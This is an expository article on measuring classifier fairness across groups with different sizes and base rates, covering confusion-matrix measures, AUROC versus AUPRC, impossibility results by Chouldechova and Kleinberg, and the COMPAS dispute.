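# Measuring classifier fairness when groups differ in size and base rate

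## What is compared when a classifier is tested for fairness across groups?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. When the cases are people, the two classes are usually those who have or will have some outcome (a disease, a loan default, a second arrest) and those who do not. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a program works out the rule from past records with known outcomes. Hospitals, lenders, courts and employers use the predictions to decide whom to treat, lend to, release or hire, so it matters whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people.

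Testing a classifier for fairness usually means computing some measure of performance separately for each group, such as by sex, race or age, and comparing the values. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this disaggregated evaluation. They argue that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally not score equally on all of them, because the groups themselves differ. They therefore object to the common practice of treating a difference in scores as evidence of unfairness.

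There are many fairness measures, and their names overlap. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 metrics in 42 studies in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Most commonly used measures, however, are fractions calculated from the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

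### Four counts, and who goes in the denominator

In an example dataset of 10,000 people, 9,500 are in group A and 500 are in group B. The group share, a group's fraction of the dataset, is 95% for A and 5% for B. The base rate, the fraction of a group that has the outcome (called prevalence in medical papers), is 10% in A and 40% in B. A classifier uses people's records to flag those it predicts have the outcome.

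In group A, 950 people have the outcome and 8,550 do not. The classifier flags 760 of the 950 (true positives) and misses 190 (false negatives). Of the 8,550, it wrongly flags 855 (false positives) and leaves 7,695 unflagged (true negatives). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 760 | 190 | 950 |
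| Does not have it | 855 | 7,695 | 8,550 |
| Total | 1,615 | 7,885 | 9,500 |

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* that a dataset's confusion matrix is the sum of its groups' confusion matrices, so a fairness test on two groups uses eight counts, four from each group. The common measures all divide some of these counts by others, and they differ mainly in which people the denominator includes.

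| Measure | Among whom | What fraction | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | everyone | the classifier got right | 8,455 / 9,500 = 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | people with the outcome | it flagged | 760 / 950 = 80.0% |
| Specificity (1 − false positive rate) | people without the outcome | it left unflagged | 7,695 / 8,550 = 90.0% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | flagged people | have the outcome | 760 / 1,615 = 47.1% |
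| Negative predictive value, NPV | unflagged people | do not have it | 7,695 / 7,885 = 97.6% |
| Selection rate | everyone | it flagged | 1,615 / 9,500 = 17.0% |

In group B the classifier has the same sensitivity, 80%, and the same specificity, 90%, which does not make the other four measures equal.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to mix up because both have the 760 true positives as their numerator. A member of A who has the outcome has an 80% chance of being flagged, but a flagged member of A has slightly less than a 50% chance of having the outcome. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish the measures by their direction in time. Sensitivity and specificity work backward from the outcome, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. A doctor or loan officer has only the prediction and needs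 to judge the likely outcome, which is the direction PPV and NPV follow.

Accuracy is also misleading when the outcome is rare. A classifier that flagged nobody in group A would be right about 8,550 of 9,500 people, or 90.0%. It would be more accurate than the real classifier, at 89.0%, but would miss all 950 people who have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues note that the further the two outcomes are from an even split, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy this way.

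### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most classifiers first give each person a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the person's probability of having the outcome, and then flag everyone whose score reaches a threshold. A good choice of threshold depends on how harmful it is to flag someone who doesn't have the outcome, compared with failing to flag someone who does.

The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the often recommended threshold of 10%, it flags 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and misses 20 malignancies, giving a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of only 64%. The threshold is deliberately low and corresponds to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer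 needed. A higher threshold would spare some women the operation but miss more malignant tumours.

Sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions as the threshold changes, so people often want a measure of the score that does not depend on a single threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91.

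AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their accuracy as probabilities. Dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but women at very high risk would be told they had almost no risk. This error would show up as poor calibration. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive score r, a fraction r have the outcome, so 30% of those given 0.3 have it. The original ADNEX scores fell short of this, as the 894 women had 23% more malignancies than the sum of their scores. Calibration by group means that the scores are calibrated within each group separately. A score can be calibrated for a whole population while being too high for one group and too low for another.

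### Three families of fairness criteria

A fairness criterion requires some quantity to be the same in every group. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, which the textbook chapter *Classification* sorts into three families called independence, separation and sufficiency. Each family has a well-known criterion that applies to flags, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) credits these to Calders and Verwer (2009), Hardt and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017), respectively.

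Demographic parity, from the independence family, requires equal selection rates:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

This formula does not include the outcome, so a tester can check demographic parity without knowing who had the outcome. This is an advantage where the recorded outcomes are suspect. Matos and colleagues count 15 of their 63 metrics as independent of outcomes. The drawback is that an employer could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully among one group's applicants and carelessly among the other's, as long as it hired both groups at the same rate.

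Equalized odds, from the separation family, compares like with like as far as the outcome goes. It requires two equalities:

P(flagged | has the outcome, group A) = P(flagged | has the outcome, group B)

P(flagged | does not have it, group A) = P(flagged | does not have it, group B)

Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every group. Some papers define it with false negative and false positive rates instead, which is equivalent because the false negative rate is one minus sensitivity and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity.

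Predictive parity turns the condition around and requires equal PPV:

P(has the outcome | flagged, group A) = P(has the outcome | flagged, group B)

Under predictive parity, a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Calibration by group belongs to the same sufficiency family and applies that idea to every score value. People sometimes confuse the two, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against because calibration is a condition on each score, whereas PPV is one number for everybody above the threshold. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups and the threshold is 0.2. If the flagged members of A mostly score about 0.3 and the flagged members of B about 0.7, then about 30% of A's flagged members have the outcome and about 70% of B's, so predictive parity fails badly even though calibration by group holds. The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* says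 that in binary classification equal calibration implies equal PPV and NPV. That is correct when the flag is the only score, but not when the flag comes from applying a threshold to a finer score.

The same tutorial trains a hiring model on invented data and reports results for three groups of applicants. In this example, a flag is a job offer.

| Applicants | Selection rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
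|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 14.9% | 73.9% | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| Male | 22.6% | 81.1% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| Non-binary | 10.8% | 64.3% | 97.7% | 81.8% |

A tester who cares about PPV would find little to object to, with less than five percentage points between the highest and lowest values. Sensitivity differs by 17 points and the selection rate by 12. So the verdict on this one model depends on the criterion, and when base rates differ an imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy all three families at once. (The non-binary sensitivity also rests on very few people: the published rates and group sizes work out to 9 suitable applicants found out of 14.)

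People usually report the gap between two groups, which is one group's value minus the other's. A gap of zero means that the criterion holds exactly. Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences to ratios because a difference always lies between −1 and 1 and runs into division by zero less often. Which direction of a gap is bad depends on how a positive prediction affects the person. In hiring, a false negative is a suitable applicant who is turned away. In lending, the "positive" class is often the people who will default, so the person who loses out is the false positive, someone who would have repaid. *Classification* describes confusion about this as frequent.

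### Three things that "imbalance" can mean

Papers on fairness often describe a dataset as imbalanced without saying in what respect. The two-group example is imbalanced in three.

One is unequal group shares: 95% against 5%. In practice the small groups can be much smaller than that. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, assembled 12 datasets for testing classifiers, and in the training part of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the smallest subgroup has 506 images out of 167,093, about 0.3%. (Their subgroups combine an attribute with a label, which makes them smaller than a demographic group alone would be.)

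Class imbalance, as machine learning papers usually use the term, is a separate issue: the outcome is rare overall. In the example, 1,150 of the 10,000 people (11.5%) have the outcome. This is the average of the two groups' base rates, weighted by group share: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40%.

Base rates can also differ between groups, for example 10% in one and 40% in another. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, call this prevalence imbalance and distinguish it from group-size imbalance. Such differences are common in medicine. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the hospital admission rate was 56.20% among emergency patients aged 65 or over and 31.45% among younger ones, and the model applied the same threshold to both groups.

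A rare outcome, unequal group sizes and different base rates can occur separately. If B had the same 10% base rate as A, the outcome would still be rare and the groups would still be unequal in size, but their base rates would not differ. If instead each group had 5,000 members and the base rates stayed at 10% and 40%, the groups would be equal in size and the outcome would not be especially rare, at 25% overall, but the base rates would differ as much as before. A dataset's overall base rate and group shares therefore don't show whether the groups' base rates differ. Brzezinski and colleagues use these two quantities, which would be 0.115 and 0.05 in the example. Those values would not change if both groups instead had a base rate of 11.5%.

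It also matters which data are imbalanced. Developers fit a classifier on training data and compute its measures on test data, which are records not used in the fitting. Any of the three imbalances can be present in the training data, the test data or both, and researchers who write about imbalance do not always mean the same one. Yang and colleagues define class imbalance and attribute imbalance (their term for underrepresented attributes) as a skew in the training data that is absent from the test data. Ma and colleagues also study how skewed training data change what a classifier learns, but they always judge the result on the true population. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) instead examines differing base rates among the people a finished model classifies.

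If a hospital trains a model on records in which B is 5% of patients and then tests it on equal numbers from each group, the model may have learned little about B, but the test can measure how well the model performs for that group. If the hospital instead trains on equal numbers and tests on records in which B is 5% of patients, the model may work well for B, but the test may include too few B patients to confirm it. The 10,000 people in the example are test data, so we can't tell from their counts what the training data contained.

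### What a pooled figure hides

A developer who reports only one accuracy for the whole test set has in effect taken a weighted average:

pooled accuracy = 0.95 × accuracy in A + 0.05 × accuracy in B

With sensitivity 80% and specificity 90% in both groups, the classifier is right about 8,885 of the 10,000 people, so pooled accuracy is 88.85%. If its sensitivity in B falls to 40% and nothing else changes, it finds 80 of the 200 people in B who have the outcome, down from 160. Accuracy within B drops by 16 percentage points, but pooled accuracy drops by less than one point, to 88.05%. Even if the classifier found none of these 200 people, pooled accuracy would still be 87.25%, and few people would take that as a sign that the model had failed an entire group.

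Matos and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for a model that does well on the population and poorly in some subgroup. A pooled figure hides more of the poor performance when the subgroup makes up less of the figure's denominator, and for some measures that share differs from the subgroup's share of the population. Pooled sensitivity counts only people with the outcome, and B supplies 200 of those 1,150, or 17%, because of its high base rate. The same failure in B lowers pooled sensitivity from 80% to 73%, a drop that someone might notice. If B's base rate were 10% like A's, it would supply only 50 of 1,000, and pooled sensitivity would fall to 78%.

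## Which measures change with the base rate alone?

In group B, the example classifier flags 160 of the 200 people who have the outcome and misses 40. It wrongly flags 30 of the 300 who do not have the outcome and leaves 270 unflagged.

| Measure | Group A (base rate 10%) | Group B (base rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 86% |
| PPV | 47% | 84% |
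| NPV | 98% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Selection rate | 17% | 38% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, so every gap in the table comes from the base rates. A tester would conclude that the classifier does worse in B by looking at accuracy or NPV, but much better there by looking at PPV or F1 (a combination of PPV and sensitivity).

### The measures as functions of the base rate

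Write p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. As fractions of the whole group, the true positives are then ps, the false negatives p(1 − s), the false positives (1 − p)(1 − c) and the true negatives (1 − p)c. Putting these into the definitions gives:

accuracy = ps + (1 − p)c

selection rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

NPV = (1 − p)c / [(1 − p)c + p(1 − s)]

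F1 = 2ps / [ps + p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) expresses accuracy as a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. The base rate sets the weights. Accuracy falls from A to B here only because sensitivity is lower than specificity. With a lower threshold, sensitivity might be 90% and specificity 80%, and accuracy would then be higher in B than in A.

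The selection rate is also linear in the base rate, with slope s + c − 1. The slope is 0.7 in the example, so raising the base rate by 30 percentage points raises the selection rate by 21 points. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* shows that if a useful classifier selects two groups at equal rates and their base rates then change, demographic parity still holds only if the changes are in one particular ratio. Such changes do not affect equalized odds.

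PPV is easier to follow in odds. The odds that a flagged person has the outcome equal the odds for the whole group multiplied by s/(1 − c), which is 0.8/0.1 = 8. In A the odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, a PPV of 47%. In B they go from 2:3 to 16:3, a PPV of 84%. PPV changes fastest where the outcome is rare, rising from 7.5% at a base rate of 1% to 14% at 2%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* also warns of this sensitivity to small changes but associates it with low specificity. For rare outcomes, PPV is more sensitive when specificity is high, because it starts out rising by about s/(1 − c) points for each point of base rate, and that ratio increases with specificity.

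Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions and compared its results across subgroups of the test images. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, mostly in line with their base rates, but AUROC did not differ significantly.

### F1 and balanced accuracy

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. It equals the number of true positives divided by the sum of that number and the average of the two error counts, which in B is 160 / (160 + 35) = 0.82. The formula does not include true negatives. A rule that flagged everybody would have an F1 of 0.18 in A and 0.57 in B, and Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, argue that this rule is the baseline an F1 value has to beat. By that standard, a classifier with an F1 of 0.55 would be useful in A but worse than flagging everybody in B.

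Van Calster and colleagues also object to F1, the only one of the 32 measures they examine that fails both of their tests. A measure passes the first test if its expected value is best when a model gives the correct probabilities. It passes the second if it either measures only statistical performance or properly weighs the costs of errors.

Researchers often choose a measure because their classes are imbalanced, without checking that it deals with the imbalance. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, collected such justifications, many of them for macro F1, which averages the F1 of the positive class with that of the negative class. Opitz then tested formally whether the measures change when you multiply the counts for people with the outcome by one number and the counts for people without it by another. Accuracy and macro F1 both change. In the example, macro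 F1 is 0.76 in A and 0.85 in B. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between flags and outcomes and is also commonly chosen for imbalanced data, rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity, does not change with the base rate alone. Opitz shows that it equals the accuracy a classifier would have if both outcomes were equally common. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that, for two classes, balanced accuracy is also a rescaling of Youden's index, s + c − 1, which the paper calls informedness.

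However, balanced accuracy treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine. It can also hide a trade-off between them. A sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 100% average 85% too, so two groups with equal balanced accuracy may face very different errors.

### Ranking measures: AUROC and AUPRC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. If the number of people with the outcome quadruples and the distribution of their scores stays the same, there are four times as many possible pairs, but AUROC doesn't change.

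The expected value of AUROC does not depend on the class ratio. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, confirmed this by simulation. They drew 10,000 scores at a time for three classifiers of different quality, with 1%, 10% and 50% positives, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed the same across the three percentages. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, nonetheless list AUROC among the measures that are sensitive to class ratio. This is fair only as a warning about small samples, where the estimate is erratic if there are few positives.

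The main alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Many papers report average precision, a simple approximation to this area. PPV depends on the base rate, so the whole curve does too. Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is 0.10 in A and 0.40 in B.

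Suppose that in both groups a score's false positive rate is the cube of its sensitivity at every threshold, so a threshold that finds half the people with the outcome wrongly flags an eighth of those without it. The score's AUROC is then 0.75 in each group, but its AUPRC is 0.42 in A and 0.72 in B because their base rates differ.

Correcting AUPRC for its chance level does not remove its dependence on the base rate. For this score, subtracting the chance level leaves 0.32 in both groups, but the remainder falls to 0.14 at a base rate of 1%. Dividing by the chance level gives 4.2 in A and 1.8 in B. Richardson and colleagues tried both corrections and a rescaling between chance and perfection. All three failed because the effect of the base rate on AUPRC varies with the quality of the classifier. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026)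 reports the divided version as an "enrichment ratio". This ratio describes how far a model improves on chance for one complication, but its maximum is far higher for a rare complication than for a common one.

### Precision-recall-gain and a common base rate

Flach and Kull proposed a more careful rescaling. A classifier whose PPV or sensitivity is below the base rate loses to the rule that flags everyone, so they keep only the range from p to 1 and stretch it to run from 0 to 1. They stretch it on a harmonic scale, to match the way F1 combines the two quantities:

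precision gain = (PPV − p) / [(1 − p) PPV]

recall gain = (s − p) / [(1 − p) s]

Plotting precision gain against recall gain gives the precision-recall-gain curve, which fixes several faults of the ordinary precision-recall curve. The rule that flags everyone is always in the same corner, a mixture of two classifiers can achieve any performance on the straight line between their points, and the area under the curve is meaningful because it determines an expected F1 on the new scale. Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 tasks by the area under each type of curve, and the best model differed in 24% of the tasks.

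The rescaling is less useful for comparing groups, because it removes the base rate from precision but adds it to recall. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, Williams (2020) rewrote both gains in terms of sensitivity, false positive rate and base rate. Precision gain reduces to 1 − (1 − c)/s, where 1 − c is the false positive rate and s is sensitivity, and is 0.875 in both A and B. Recall gain depends on the base rate, so it is 0.97 in A and 0.83 in B even though sensitivity is 80% in each.

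The area therefore also depends on the base rate, sometimes severely. For the cube-shaped score above, it equals 1 − p, which is 0.90 in A and 0.60 in B, so the gap is large and now in the opposite direction. Sutariya and Petersen include the gain curve in their software for comparing subgroups and describe it as a remedy for base-rate dependence, which overstates what it does. They also found that the area can be undefined in small groups. If 10 people in a group of 200 have the outcome, and one of those 10 has the single highest score, the curve starts at a sensitivity of 10%, past the 5% where the area should begin.

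A more direct solution is to recompute the measure in every group at one shared base rate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this for PPV and for the measures built on it. (They call the results calibrated metrics, which has nothing to do with the calibration of risk scores.) With a reference base rate p₀, the formula is the usual one with p₀ in place of p:

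PPV at p₀ = p₀s / [p₀s + (1 − p₀)(1 − c)]

If p₀ is set to 11.5%, the combined base rate of the two example groups, both groups have a PPV of 51% and an F1 of 0.62. The AUPRC of the cube-shaped score becomes 0.44 in both. Siblini and colleagues found that the formula closely matched a slower method on credit card data with 0.17% fraud. The slower method deletes cases at random until the data reach the wanted base rate, repeats this many times, and averages the results.

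The choice of p₀ affects how the corrected measure ranks models. On four datasets with base rates below 1%, setting p₀ to 50% produced rankings closer to those of AUROC than to those of the original measures, because false positives then counted for much less. Siblini and colleagues advise setting p₀ near the real base rate. The corrected PPV describes the classifier and should not be read as a patient's chance of having the outcome. Doctors need the uncorrected PPV, which is still 84% for flagged members of B.

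Siegl and colleagues keep AUPRC but change what each subgroup's score is compared with. Their software searches a dataset for subgroups in which a model performs unusually badly. Searching by raw AUPRC would tend to turn up subgroups with unusual base rates, so they compare each candidate with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance and count how many do as badly.

### Is AUPRC better when the outcome is rare?

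Much of the machine learning literature recommends AUPRC over AUROC for rare outcomes, and the recommendation is partly sound. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the same point on the ROC curve, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives when there were 1,000 negatives and 1,600 when there were 10,000. Someone who has to follow up every flag would call the first result good and the second poor, even though the ROC curve is identical.

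Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested tools that search a worm genome for genes of a certain type, with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates. The tool with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054. Another tool had an AUROC of 0.772 but an AUPRC of 0.106, so it was the better choice for a laboratory that could check only the top-ranked candidates. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for similar reasons, since it does nothing to limit the proportion of false alarms among the detections. It also rejects AUPRC, which does not keep that proportion below a set limit.

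These are arguments for looking at PPV in the population where a model will work. They don't establish that AUPRC is the better way to choose between models, and still less that it is fairer. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was superior under class imbalance, 167 of them without citing any source. Their own analysis starts by writing the two areas in the same form:

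AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / selection rate(t)]

Here FPR is the false positive rate, and t runs over the scores of the people who have the outcome. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − p, the formulas differ only in that AUPRC divides the FPR by the selection rate. High thresholds select few people, so AUPRC weights false positives there heavily, while AUROC weights them equally at every threshold.

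When a person without the outcome is ranked just above a person with it, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but the gain in PPV depends on where they are. Suppose the top-ranked person does not have the outcome and the second does. Swapping them raises PPV, measured at the position of the person with the outcome, from 1/2 to 1. If the two are instead at ranks 100 and 101, and the lower one is the 50th person with the outcome, the swap raises PPV from 50/101 to 50/100, about a hundredth as much.

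McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that the higher mistake always counts for more in AUPRC. That holds as long as PPV does not rise further down the list, which is usually but not always the case. For example, a list might start with ten people without the outcome, followed by ten with it, then one without it and one with it. Correcting the lower mistake in this list raises AUPRC more than correcting the higher one.

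Rank matters for fairness because, if the scores are accurate, a group with a low base rate has mostly low scores, and the highest places go to the other group. McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting version of this for scores that are perfectly calibrated in the low-rate group. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable single correction for AUPRC involves two members of the higher-rate group approaches 1. A developer who repeatedly picks the model with the best overall AUPRC will tend to pick improvements for the group in which the outcome is more common.

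The theorem does not give the size of the effect at realistic base rates, so McDermott and colleagues ran experiments. In the first, two simulated groups had base rates of 5% and 1% and started with an AUROC of about 0.85. Repeatedly correcting the mistake that most improved overall AUPRC helped the 5% group far more, whereas doing the same for overall AUROC helped both about equally. In a second version, they shuffled scores at random and kept the best of 15 attempts. Selecting by AUPRC even lowered the AUROC of the 1% group. But the first version used only 200 people per group and the second only 100, so the 1% group had about two people with the outcome in the first and one in the second. The simulations demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of its usual size.

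In their second set of experiments, McDermott and colleagues used four public datasets on income, re-arrest, law school and hospital patients, dividing each once by sex and once by race. They trained many models on each dataset and tested whether an advantage for the higher-rate group was more strongly associated with high overall AUPRC than with high overall AUROC. Results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, but the predicted pattern appeared where they differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905). It was mild throughout, as one might expect, since none of the real groups had base rates that differed nearly as much as the fivefold ratio in the simulation.

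AUPRC is still useful in some settings. McDermott and colleagues recommend it where false positives are expensive and equity between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Flach and Kull defend precision and recall for web search, where nearly every page is irrelevant and correctly leaving out an irrelevant page has no value. Van Calster and colleagues reply that this rarely applies in medicine, where sparing a healthy person an operation has value.

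To compare groups on the top of the ranking, one could use a partial AUROC, which covers only low false positive rates. Richardson and colleagues show that limiting the false positive rate to 10% distinguishes classifiers that the full AUROC does not, and that the result does not change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that such a limit has no basis in the consequences of a decision. Their objection concerns whether a model is worth using, so the partial AUROC can still be used to compare rankings.

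### Which measures can be compared directly

| Comparable between groups with different base rates | Need a common base rate first |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity | Accuracy, PPV, NPV, selection rate |
| Balanced accuracy, Youden's index | F1, macro F1, Matthews correlation coefficient |
| AUROC, partial AUROC | AUPRC, average precision |
| Precision gain | Recall gain, area under the precision-recall-gain curve |

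Whether to apply the correction depends on the question. A regulator who wants two groups to receive loans at equal rates needs the actual selection rates, because recomputing them at a shared base rate would remove the difference the regulator is concerned about. The correction is useful for testing whether the classifier itself works differently in the two groups.

The sorting assumes that people with the outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that people without it do too, even if the base rates differ. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* assumes the equivalent for a single group over time, and considers it most plausible when exposure to a risk has changed but the signs of the outcome have not. For example, a disease may become more common in a town because more people catch it, with the same symptoms as before. If it instead becomes more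 common because doctors have started to diagnose milder cases, the new cases will probably have lower scores than the old ones. Sensitivity will then fall although the classifier has not changed, and specificity and AUROC may shift too.

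## Which measures can be equal across groups at the same time?

The example classifier has equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but its PPV is 47% in A and 84% in B. A better design cannot generally remove that gap while keeping sensitivity and specificity equal. Two papers showed this at about the same time, one for flags and one for risk scores.

### Chouldechova's identity

The odds formula for PPV connects four quantities: the base rate, PPV, sensitivity and specificity. Any three of them determine the fourth. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, solves for the false positive rate (FPR, one minus specificity), using the false negative rate (FNR, one minus sensitivity):

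FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a developer wants a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. In group A, where the base rate is 10%, the FPR must be 1/9 × 2/3 × 0.8, or about 6%. In group B, where the base rate is 40%, the FPR must be 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.8, or about 36%.

The difference in false positive rates follows from the counts. With a PPV of 60%, there are two false positives for every three true positives. Group A has 760 true positives, and therefore about 507 false positives among 8,550 people without the outcome, a rate of about 6%. Group B has 160 true positives, and therefore about 107 false positives among only 300 people without the outcome, a rate of about 36%.

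If base rates differ, the identity allows equal PPV, FPR and FNR across groups only when PPV is 100% or sensitivity is zero. A classifier that never flags anyone wrongly but misses 20% of the people with the outcome in each group meets the first condition, so the exception doesn't require perfect prediction, as people often say it does. Its NPV would still differ, at 98% in A and 88% in B.

The same kind of algebra settles other combinations:

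| Equal in both groups | What follows if base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity, PPV | No false positives, or no true positives |
| Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV | The classifier is right about everybody, or wrong about everybody |
| Sensitivity, specificity, selection rate | Sensitivity equals the false positive rate, so flags carry no information |
| Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy | Sensitivity equals specificity |
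| Selection rate, PPV | Sensitivity is lower in the group with the higher base rate |

The last combination is easy to achieve but can miss most of the people with the outcome in one group. If a classifier flags 10% of each group with a PPV of 60% in both, it flags 60% of the people with the outcome in A but only 15% of those in B.

### Calibration and average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration by group, balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class. Balance for the positive class requires people with the outcome to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for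 people without the outcome.

The proof takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let m1 be the average score of people with the outcome and m0 that of people without it. Then:

p = p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0

which rearranges to p(1 − m1) = (1 − p)m0. The balance conditions make m1 and m0 the same in both groups, so this equation must hold for two different values of p. That is possible only if m1 = 1 and m0 = 0. Since no score lies outside the range from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must then score exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0.

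For example, if people with the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, calibration requires people without it to have an average score of 0.04 in A and 0.27 in B.

When groups have equal base rates, the three conditions are compatible, but there may be no useful score that meets them all. Giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three but does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even with equal base rates, the most accurate score can violate balance, and achieving balance then requires a less accurate score. Their proof does not depend on how the scores are computed, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as an algorithm's.

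### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers were responses to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored, and treated a score of 5 or more as a flag.

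| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV implied by the rows above | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. The developer, Northpointe (later equivant), replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, ProPublica had relied on statistics that "did not take into account the different base rates". ProPublica's other critics pointed out that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

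Chouldechova confirmed both sides' figures. At ProPublica's threshold and above, COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity but had large gaps between groups in both error rates. The gaps persisted at the higher threshold preferred by some critics, who had called ProPublica's too low.

The identity makes some gap unavoidable here, but the gap's size can vary. If white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 28%. The groups' false positive rates would then have differed by 17 points and their false negative rates not at all, instead of both differing by about 20 points. So the base rates alone do not explain the particular errors COMPAS made.

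Gaps in error rates can cause harm even when they are unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a case where flagged defendants receive a longer penalty than unflagged ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts.

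*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year base rate to 45.1% from a corrected 36.2%. The correction changes PPV and NPV but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because they do not depend on the base rate. The error therefore affects ProPublica's own figures less than the PPVs in the developer's defence.

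### Calibrated scores with equalized odds

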